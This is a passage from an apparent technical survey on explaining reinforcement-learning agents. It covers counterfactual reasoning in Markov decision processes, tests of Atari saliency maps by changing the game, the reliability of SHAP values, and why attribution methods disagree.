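An altered state can be possible without being reachable from the current one. For example, an agent that never drops its key cannot return from the open door to a state in which it lacks the key. That state helps explain why the agent moves forward, but neither the agent nor an overseer could still bring it about. A practical alternative must meet a stricter requirement, that the agent can reach it from the current state with the actions it has.

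An explanation can respect such constraints by changing actions instead of states. It replaces one or more actions in a recorded run and lets the rules of the environment determine which states follow. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes work by Tsirtsis and colleagues that looks for sequences of actions that would have earned more reward than the recorded one. Every state reached this way is reachable from where the run began. But if the environment involves chance, the data may not determine which of these states would have followed.

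### What would have happened in the same run

The question is easy to answer for the delivery robot because nothing in its environment is random. A robot that got stranded would have earned +6 if it had charged first.

Suppose a robot can take a bridge or a tunnel, and each is blocked on half of all days. One day it takes the bridge and gets stuck. If floods always block both routes together, the tunnel would have been blocked too. If the city closes one whenever it opens the other, the tunnel would have been open. If the closures are unrelated, the chance that it was open is one half. The robot's records would show a 50 per cent success rate on each route in all three cases. More trips would not reveal which case is true, because the robot never tries both routes on the same day.

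A structural causal model makes the missing information explicit. It writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a random variable U that contains all the chance at that step:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst works out which values of U are consistent with what happened, then changes the action and applies f again with those values. The transition probabilities give how often each next state follows each action, but they don't determine which result of one action goes with which result of another under the same U.

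Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states. The action the agent took leads to states 1 through 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. An alternative action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The agent ended up in state 2, and the question is where the alternative would have led.

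A simple causal model draws a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into intervals, one for each possible next state, each as long as that state's probability. If the states are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, then ending up in state 2 means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that interval belongs to state 3, so the agent would certainly have reached state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, the same interval belongs to state 4 under the alternative action, so the agent would have reached state 4. Both models reproduce every transition probability exactly, so no amount of transition data can show which is right.

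A simulator does not solve this problem. An analyst can get a definite answer by repeating a run with the same random numbers, as Mahale did in the artificial chain. But a simulator with the same probabilities would give a different answer if its code listed the next states in a different order. Counterfactual credit methods that hold chance events fixed have the same ambiguity.

### The Gumbel-max model

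Oberst and Sontag find the answer "state 3" counterintuitive. The alternative action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and makes state 3 less likely, so it is odd that it should turn a 2 into a 3. They therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities under the action taken and p′ those under the alternative. If the agent reached state i, the alternative could have led to a different state j only if

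$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In the example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. The condition allows a switch to state 4 but not to state 3.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition and works for any set of discrete probabilities. It draws a separate random number gⱼ for each next state from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and selects the state with the highest log pⱼ + gⱼ. For a counterfactual, the analyst draws sets of numbers consistent with the observed result, then selects the state again using the alternative action's probabilities. In the example, the agent would have ended up in state 2 with probability 0.77 and state 4 with probability 0.23.

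Counterfactual stability is an assumption about the world, and it can be wrong. The bridge and the tunnel are equally likely to be blocked, so the condition implies that if the bridge was blocked, the tunnel would certainly have been blocked too. That is correct if floods close both at once, but if the city alternates the closures, the tunnel would have been open. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test the choice of model. They write that "simply knowing the MDP is insufficient", where an MDP (Markov decision process) describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.

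Their main experiment shows how counterfactual runs can still be useful. They learned a treatment policy from 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with blood glucose and diabetes hidden from the learner. Standard estimates wrongly put this policy above the simulated doctors' policy, and the counterfactual estimate was just as high. But the counterfactual runs also identified individual patients, about 10 per cent of the 1,000, who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy.

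In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge once the other three vital signs were normal and treatment stopped. The counterfactual was false, but it drew attention to a case where a doctor with the full chart could see the error.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

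Other researchers calculate the range of possible answers across all compatible causal models. In principle, this means considering every function from state-action pairs to next states, and there are 10²⁰ such functions with just 10 states and 2 actions. Lally and colleagues proved that for a Markov decision process with known probabilities, the range reduces to short formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly.

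Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In Oberst and Sontag's example, the formulas allow any probability from 0 to 1 for states 2, 3 and 4. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and add a condition they call monotonicity. It requires the next state that occurred to be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it ordinarily is under the alternative action. A next state that could have occurred but didn't must be no more likely than it ordinarily is under that action. The Gumbel-max model can violate this second requirement, and in one of their examples it raises the probability of such a state from 0.60 to 0.65.

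The table applies all of these approaches to the four-state example.

| Next state | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Gumbel-max | Range without assumptions | Range with stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The ranges are wider in more random environments. With both assumptions, the average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world, 0.14 in a sepsis simulator and 0.55 in a more random grid world. Uncertainty also accumulates over time, so delayed consequences are the hardest to establish for a particular run. For example, if a counterfactual path takes five steps, each with a probability between 0.5 and 1, the probability of the whole path is anywhere between 0.03 and 1.

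Averages over many runs do not have this problem. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactual returns over all the runs a policy might produce gives the ordinary expected return of the alternative policy. Lally and colleagues confirmed that both their ranges and the Gumbel-max model gave good estimates of this average in a grid world. Matching this average is a useful check on the calculations, but every compatible causal model passes it, so it provides no evidence about what would have happened in any single run.

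This also limits how much the problem matters to an overseer with a veto. Before the robot chooses a route, there is no result to explain, and she can use the transition probabilities to compare the expected returns of the bridge and the tunnel. She needs a causal model only afterwards, if she wants to know whether blocking the action would have prevented a particular failure.

### The fewest actions that would have changed the result

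For that kind of investigation, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) presents a method for finding the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected return above a chosen threshold. The result must hold for every causal model within the method's bounds. The method also allows for errors in the transition probabilities, which analysts usually have to estimate from a limited number of runs.

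The method works backwards from the end of the recorded run and keeps track of k, the number of changes still allowed:

$$V^*(s,t,k) = \max_a \min_{P} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\bigl[R(s,a) + V^*(s',\,t+1,\,k - \mathbb{1}[a \neq a_t])\bigr]$$

Here aₜ is the action the agent actually took at step t, and P ranges over all transition probabilities within the bounds. Choosing a different action uses one change, and when k reaches zero, the agent must repeat the recorded actions. Taking the minimum means evaluating each plan in its worst case.

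In one grid-world run, the agent walked into a fire. When the method was allowed one change, it altered the second action so that the agent moved back towards the start. Most of the resulting paths avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. When it was allowed two changes, it altered the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60 per cent of the paths reached the goal. Which action appears to be at fault therefore depends on whether the investigator asks how the agent could have avoided the fire or how it could have reached the goal.

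Considering only one causal model can make a failure look easier to prevent than it was. Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough, especially in one of the grid worlds and in an aircraft task. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses ice with holes in it, the plans that Lally and colleagues derived from 100,000 simulated runs had an average worst-case return of 34.6, almost the same as with exact transition probabilities. Plans based on the Gumbel-max model averaged −4.8. This comparison favours their method because it optimises the worst case, and the Gumbel-max plans would do better if that model were true.

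## Saliency maps tested by changing the game

To make a saliency map of an Atari agent, an analyst alters the picture on the screen, often in ways that never occur in the game. An analyst who controls the game can instead move the ball or the enemies and check whether the agent responds as the map suggests. In their early study *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen used this method to test explanations that researchers commonly drew from saliency maps.

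They first searched 90 papers for claims about an agent based on saliency maps, and found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Every claim treated the bright areas as the agent's focus of attention. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three were tested further. In one of the three, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent went past without eating it.

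Some of the other claims would be hard to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

### Pixels and game states

An Atari game keeps an internal state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and draws each picture from it. The agent's network receives only the picture. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what each one changes.

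| Intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes, by accident | Moving the player's character to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the image, which often produces impossible states. A change in pixels also may not correspond to a change in anything a person would name, such as a tunnel or an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game state and rendered a new image from it. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets experimenters set the state directly.

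They also stated each claim so that an experiment could contradict it. The claim had to name the objects that were bright in the saliency map, what the agent had supposedly learned about them and the resulting behaviour. If an agent has learned to recognise an object, that object should stay about as bright after a semantics-preserving change. They tested three such claims on agents for Breakout and Amidar, using gradient, blur-based and object saliency maps.

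### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around above it. The tunnel tends to be bright on saliency maps, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. Greydanus and colleagues, for instance, described a "tunneling mode" that their agent entered within a single frame.

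Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became dimmer in the saliency map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left to mirror the original scene. The bright pattern still didn't reappear around the tunnel, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's location. They conclude that the aiming explanation does not hold for all tunnels. This goes slightly beyond the experiment, which measured the maps but not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at tunnels on both sides even if its map highlights only one.

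The second case, which did measure performance, used Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man in which the player must cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, although a person would not need the score to choose a move. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have learned to use the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways and measuring reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps of 50 games.

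The agent earned less reward with the altered scores, usually because it died early, and it did worst when the score changed erratically. Yet the score display stayed about as bright on the saliency maps as in the original game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was 0.041 with a fixed score, 0.119 when the score counted down from 3,000, 0.142 when it switched to a random number every 5 to 20 steps, and 0.274 when it reset to zero at similar intervals. The main text describes all but one of these as statistically insignificant, but the detailed results show that only the lowest is insignificant. All four are weak, since even the highest means that changes in saliency account for less than 8 per cent of the variation in reward changes.

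The loss of reward suggests that the agent did depend on the score, as the map indicated. But the map looked much the same whether the agent survived or died early, because a strong reaction to the score can lead to a good move or a fatal one.

In the third case, enemies near the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. The object maps provided little evidence for this. When Atrey and colleagues moved each of the five enemies closer or further away, the correlation between its distance from the player and its saliency was between −0.063 and 0.039.

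In the blur-based maps, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters set the distances themselves, only one enemy's correlation was still statistically significant, at −0.126. The intervention was necessary because something that usually changes along with distance, such as the enemy's place on the board, may have produced most of the original pattern.

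These cases cover two games and one type of agent, and Atrey and colleagues chose behaviours that looked unusual, interesting or popular, so the results don't show how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong. But they show that a plausible explanation can fail a simple test. The paper recommends using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

### A plausible map of Pong

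In a later example, the failure is harder to spot because the maps look right. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made saliency maps for Pong agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible player would watch. The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing. A person could still return the ball, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

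The cause was the opponent's program, which makes its paddle follow the ball. The vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can use the paddle to locate the ball. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this through a different kind of agent, which chooses its moves with a human-readable decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers removed the opponent from this agent's inputs, the agent learned to play both versions of the game.

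The original maps were not exactly wrong, since they highlighted the opponent's paddle among other objects. But they can't show whether the agent uses the paddle's position to outplay the opponent or as a substitute for the ball's position.

A paddle is never missing in ordinary Pong, so some of the collapse might come from the unfamiliar picture. Another variant keeps everything visible but makes the opponent stand still while the ball approaches the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance.

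Greydanus and colleagues suspected a similar problem years earlier. As the ball approached their Pong agent, the map showed little besides the agent's paddle, and they inferred that the agent had overfitted to its predictable opponent. This inference was one of the untested claims in the 2020 survey. The later experiments used different agents, but they make the suspicion more credible.

Blüml and colleagues ran this kind of test on many more games, and most of their changes made the games easier. In one variant of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played both the original and an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

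They conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and that only altering the environment can expose this. However, an agent that has never seen stationary traffic may fail just because the scene is new. A lower score also doesn't show which shortcut the agent was using, though in Pong the readable decision tree did.

### Can people spot a planted shortcut?

Maps can be more helpful when a shortcut relies on something a good player would never look at. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. The pixels encoded an expert agent's most likely move. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert with these hints and a control group with random hint pixels. All the agents reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by how they played, but the saliency maps clearly showed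 that the first group relied on the hints.

They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

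With the maps, 67.7 per cent also identified the hint pixels as the main information the first agent used. This is good evidence that a map can help non-experts find a flaw, because the researchers had planted the flaw and knew the right answer. But the improvement amounts to seven students, and no separate group watched the videos twice without maps. The flaw was also unusually easy to see, because the hints were in a part of the screen with no role in the game. The students did not have to work out how the agent used a legitimate object, as they would have in Pong.

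*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) introduced object saliency maps and tested them with 40 participants, who could match the maps to the Pacman scenes they came from. This shows that the maps were recognisable, but people could match a map to its scene even if the map misrepresented the agent's reasons.

### SHAP importance and return

More favourable evidence comes from agents that control simulated machines. In 2024, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the features with the highest SHAP scores are also the ones an agent most needs to obtain a high return. They studied a lunar lander and five simulated robots that have to move forward quickly. Each action consists of several numbers, such as the torque on each joint. The importance of feature j is

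$$FI_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\phi^{(n)}_{j,i}\bigr|$$

where A is the number of components in the action, σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i, and φ is the feature's SHAP score for that component in one of N = 1,000 states. The importance therefore measures how far a feature typically moves the action, in either direction.

Engelhardt and colleagues measured how much the agent's performance depended on a feature by replacing the feature with its average value throughout 100 episodes and recording the return. If SHAP importance reflects performance, replacing more important features should lower the return more, so importance and return should have a strong negative correlation.

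| Task | Number of features | Correlation between importance and return with the feature hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.829 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 |

In five of the six tasks, importance was a reasonable guide to performance, though the more complex tasks had many exceptions. For the hopper it was useless, because hiding any feature drastically reduced the return.

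Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the episodes in which hiding a supposedly unimportant feature had led to a low return. In every one, the robot fell over or reached a state that ended the episode early. They suggest that such failures are more likely in unstable environments. A small error by a hopping robot can end the run and all its future rewards, whereas a swimming robot cannot fall. SHAP measures how much the action changes, and in these environments a tiny change in the action may cause a large change in the return.

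They also trained new hopper agents, each without access to one feature from the start. For 8 of the 11 features, the new agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. Most features were therefore not essential to the task, even though the original agent depended on them.

Averages and single-feature tests can also mislead. A swimmer that could not see the angle of its front tip swam very well in some episodes and stopped completely in others. For several agents, hiding certain features one at a time did little harm, but hiding them together often caused a complete breakdown.

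According to the study, an abrupt change in a feature's SHAP score over time need not mean that the feature's role has changed. In one run of the swimmer, the score of a velocity feature switched from strongly positive to strongly negative at the same moment that the rotor's action reversed. The scores must add up to the action minus its average, so a feature that contributes strongly has to reverse with the action.

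### Attention over the course of training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured saliency across many agents instead of inspecting single maps by eye. They added up the saliency within each object, averaged it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and tracked each object's share during training. Comparing agents on the same inputs reduces the effect of distortions in the maps, such as a tendency to highlight edges, so the remaining differences should mostly reflect differences between the networks.

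Beylier and colleagues compared Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two variants of Q-learning, had about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO agents. This suggested that changing the bricks would affect the DQN and QR-DQN agents more, so the researchers changed the bricks' colour. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

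They also looked for the cause by varying the size of the replay buffer, which stores past experiences that DQN and QR-DQN train on repeatedly. Larger buffers increased the bricks' share of saliency from about 25 to 60 per cent, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with the new colour. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward, and in another, the agent also earned points for hitting the second. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the higher share of saliency, even after the colours were swapped. Agents trained with a second ball that did not affect the reward still gave it some attention and sometimes hit it, which could not be seen from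 their scores.

The third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press the correct one of four buttons, and the agents relied more on sensing the arm's position than on vision. Agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons, which Beylier and colleagues take as a sign that the original agents had overfitted. But an agent has little need to look at buttons that never move. The agents trained with moving buttons also averaged a score of only −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the comparison is between agents of very different skill.

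These profiles describe an agent's general habits, not its reasons for a particular action. The analyst also has to define the objects in advance, and the profiles can miss relations between objects, such as distances. The shortcut in Pong was one such relation, the difference in height between the two paddles.

### From a map to an experiment

A saliency map is therefore best used to suggest hypotheses, which an intervention can then test. The Breakout experiment with recoloured bricks is a good example. The researchers used the maps to predict which agents would fail, changed the relevant objects, and measured the agents' rewards instead of making another map. They also changed other parts of the picture to check that the agents were not sensitive to just any new colour.

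Researchers can also change the agent. *Understanding RL Vision* analysed an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The researchers then edited the agent's weights to blind it to certain hazards and checked which hazards caused the edited agent to fail.

Dark areas of a map can also suggest a hypothesis. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that a weak Ms. Pacman agent was not tracking the ghosts, so they examined the rewards and found that the agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They had to know already that ghosts are dangerous, because the map does not show which ignored objects the agent should be watching.

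The delivery robot's charge has a behaviour score of zero for the same reason. An engineer who knows that a low charge could strand the robot might see the zero as a warning and run test deliveries at low charge. She would have to run them in a simulator or before the robot enters service, because an overseer at the depot has no time to experiment.

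## Why attribution methods disagree about the same agent

Two attribution methods can produce different saliency maps for the same agent taking the same action in the same state. One map might highlight the ball and the other the score display. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Before choosing a map to plan her next experiment, an engineer has to know whether the maps conflict or only measure different things.

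### Measuring disagreement

Different methods give scores in different units, so researchers usually compare rankings. Suppose two methods rank the five inputs of a self-driving car as follows.

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | Distance to the next car |
| 2 | Distance to the next car | Speed |
| 3 | Lane position | Traffic light |
| 4 | Traffic light | Lane position |
| 5 | Fuel | Fuel |

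Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, and n is the number of features. Four features differ by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both methods name. It is 1 for the top two, because both methods name speed and distance. Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same position, so it is 0 for the top two. The same two explanations therefore look very similar or completely different depending on the measure.

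Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists before defining the two agreement measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought the scores could not be compared directly, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

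Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on models including a neural network that predicted a criminal defendant's risk category from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the measure compared the top five of seven features and two random rankings would score 0.71 on average.

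Disagreement was worse for a news classifier with words as features, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) later tested text summaries and found correlations from 0.1 to 0.64 between pairs of methods.

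Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used such methods in their work, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model. Relying on intuition is risky, because the maps of the Pong agents looked sensible but did not reveal the agents' shortcut.

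### Different questions and different errors

Many disagreements arise because the methods explain different things. For example, the delivery robot's charge scores 0 when a method explains the action and −7.5 when it explains the predicted return, and both scores are correct.

Methods with the same target may still compare the input with different references. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

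$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) use artificial data to show how much the reference matters. One feature averages 2, and each unit of it adds one to the output. If the feature is at its average and the network has learned the relationship perfectly, the methods give these scores.

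| Method | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | Change in the output per unit of the feature |
| Gradient times input | 2 | Contribution compared with a value of zero |
| Integrated Gradients, zero as reference | 2 | Contribution compared with a value of zero |
| Integrated Gradients, average as reference | 0 | Contribution compared with the average value |

All four scores are right. Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on the data about defendants and argue that it comes mainly from such differences, not from some methods being better than others.

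Attributions also depend on how a method hides information. A black patch and a blur produce different images, and the marginal and conditional rules draw unknown features from different states. Some methods depend on the network's internal structure and, as Beechey and colleagues point out, can give different attributions for two models with identical outputs.

Estimation error is different because at least one of the scores is wrong. To save time, SHAP software often samples only some of the orders in which features could be revealed. Suppose an analyst estimates the robot's prediction scores from a single random order. If the charge is revealed first, the charge scores −5 and the parcel −8. If the parcel is revealed first, the charge scores −10 and the parcel −3. Two runs of the same program could therefore rank the two features' importance differently.

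Sarpong and Commey conclude that analysts can learn about the model from a disagreement between methods only to the extent that the methods share a coalition function, a reference, a path and a way of perturbing the input. They advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then to compare the coalition functions and references, and then to measure each method's estimation error. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

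Comparing attribution methods in a case where they should agree can reveal calculation errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes a linear classifier for which SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method must give identical rankings, so a correlation below 1 would have pointed to an error.

One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples shows that the rule is a little too strict. The function f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ rises steeply from zero and is almost flat at x = 1, where gradient times input gives 0.03 and Integrated Gradients, with zero as the reference, gives 0.99. The two would be equal for a straight line through zero, so the gap shows that the function has flattened out. An analyst who knows what each method computes can learn from such a difference, but it doesn't mean that either method is wrong.

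### Action values mix two quantities

Agents add a source of disagreement between attribution methods that classifiers lack. An action value is the sum of the state value and the advantage, Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a), so it combines how good the state is with how good the action is. Raw classifier scores have no meaningful counterpart to V, because adding the same number to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

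As before, the delivery robot has a low charge, an urgent parcel and no charger on its route, and it proposes to go. The table gives exact Shapley values for three outputs, averaged over the same four states.

| Output explained | Score of the charge | Score of the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| State value V | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Advantage of going | −2.5 | +5.5 |
| Action value Q of going | −10 | 0 |

The urgent parcel lowers V because the robot always goes when it has an urgent parcel, and it sometimes gets stranded. The parcel raises the advantage of going because the policy would go in that case, so going is no worse than usual. The two effects cancel in Q. An analyst explaining the advantage would rank the parcel first, while one explaining Q would conclude that the parcel is irrelevant.

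In a video game, hiding a bonus item might lower the Q-value of every move by the same amount. An attribution map of the Q-values would then highlight the item even though the item doesn't affect which move the agent chooses.

### A benchmark on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured the two quantities separately. They trained Q-learning agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game. The methods included occlusion with black patches, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, LIME, and RISE, which covers the picture with many random masks and credits pixels that were visible when the output was high.

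The fifth method, SARFA, was designed for agents. It converts the Q-values into probabilities and scores a region by how much the chosen action's probability drops when the region changes, together with how the probabilities of the other actions shift. The conversion removes V:

$$\frac{e^{V(s)+A(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(s)+A(s,b)}} = \frac{e^{A(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{A(s,b)}}$$

SARFA therefore can't detect a change that affects only the state value.

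The first test was a parameter-randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network has learned. Most of the methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer became random, because the blur method pools the changes in all actions. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

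The second test, an insertion test, starts with a fully covered picture and uncovers about 1.2 per cent of the pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. At each step it records the network's output for the action the network originally chose. If the map has found the important pixels, the output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues used the Q-value to test how well a map captures the state value, and the advantage to test how well it captures the choice of action. They covered the picture with either black or random pixels. These are the average areas for Pac-Man.

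| Map | State value, black | Advantage, black | State value, random pixels | Advantage, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| LIME (three versions) | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.67 | −0.44 to −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

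With black covering, occlusion was best for the state value and SARFA for the advantage, as expected from the formula above. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. This fits the same explanation, because the score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but gives little information about the next move.

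With random pixels, most of the methods did worse than a map of random numbers. Only RISE beat the random map on the state value, and only RISE and the blur method beat it on the advantage. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, no method in the main comparison beat the random map on the advantage.

Much of this came from a mismatch between the maps and the test. When Huber and colleagues changed the occlusion patches from black to grey, the state-value score on the test with random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98. A similar change raised SARFA's advantage score from −0.74 to 1.12. But both methods then did about as badly as the random map when the test used black. The insertion test therefore partly measures whether the map and the test hide pixels the same way. The researchers had also tuned the methods on this test, but none of the 4,918 combinations of settings they tried did well in all four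 versions.

The difference between state value and advantage is a property of the agent, and an analyst can handle it by choosing which one to explain. The effect of the covering colour is a weakness of the methods. Both tests measure only the network's output for one picture at a time, so they leave out the rest of the game.

### Newer measurements on agents

Few studies have yet measured how much attribution methods disagree about agents. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues used four methods to repeat parts of their study of saliency during training. The methods were gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), the blur method and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules.

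Gradients, SmoothGrad, the blur method and LRP all gave the same main findings about Breakout and Pong, but the amounts of saliency differed. In the custom Pong games, the first three methods put more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background, while LRP put more on the objects. The first three also gave more weight than LRP to the agent's score display. Beylier and colleagues suggest that, in blurry maps, saliency may spill over from the paddle when the paddle is near the display.

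Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has been preferred for its sharper maps, which make it easier to measure how much relevance falls on each object. But a sharp map is not necessarily accurate, because the network might really be reacting to the background. Comparisons between agents seem safer than claims about how much a single agent relies on an object.

Researchers need to know how a system works to tell which attribution map is right. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody has this knowledge for the complex systems people most want to explain. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that exactly reproduces 64 games and lets gradients pass through it. Researchers can then compare an attribution with a known mechanism, such as the path from the joystick to the screen. So far the paper demonstrates this only qualitatively, and the known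 mechanism is the console's, not that of an agent trained to play on it.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

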